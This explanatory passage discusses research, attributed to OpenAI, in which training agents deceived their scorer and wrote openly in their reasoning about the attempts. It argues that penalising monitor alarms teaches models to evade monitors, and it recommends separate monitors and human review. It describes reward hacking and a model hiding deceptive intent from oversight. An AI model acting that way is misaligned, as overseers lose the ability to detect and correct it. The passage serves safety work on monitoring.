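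OpenAI's investigation offers some indirect evidence. It found that cheating rose over the training runs, which supports the general point that training strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour the scorer fails to detect. But it didn't measure how quickly a penalty tied to an alarm would make that alarm unreliable. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, but this doesn't answer the question either, because the finding doesn't identify the cause.

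In the same investigation, OpenAI found that the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Investigators could therefore find the deception by reading what the agents wrote. A model trained to avoid suspicious wording might make the same attempts without writing about them, and the operator would then lose this evidence.

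Developers need to train models to behave better, and OpenAI plans to use more reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions. It is safer to keep at least one monitor entirely out of training, so that its output never affects the model's score or the choice between versions. Choosing the version that raises the fewest alarms also favours models that evade the monitor, though more slowly than penalising alarms directly.

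Developers can still use an alarm to find what to correct. If they trace it to a training task with no honest solution, they can repair or remove the task and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck. After retraining, they should run the separate monitor on known dangers and have people read a sample of the model's work that raised no alarm. If alarms have become rarer but the readers find as much cheating as before, the training has damaged the signal, and the developers should go back to the earlier version of the model.
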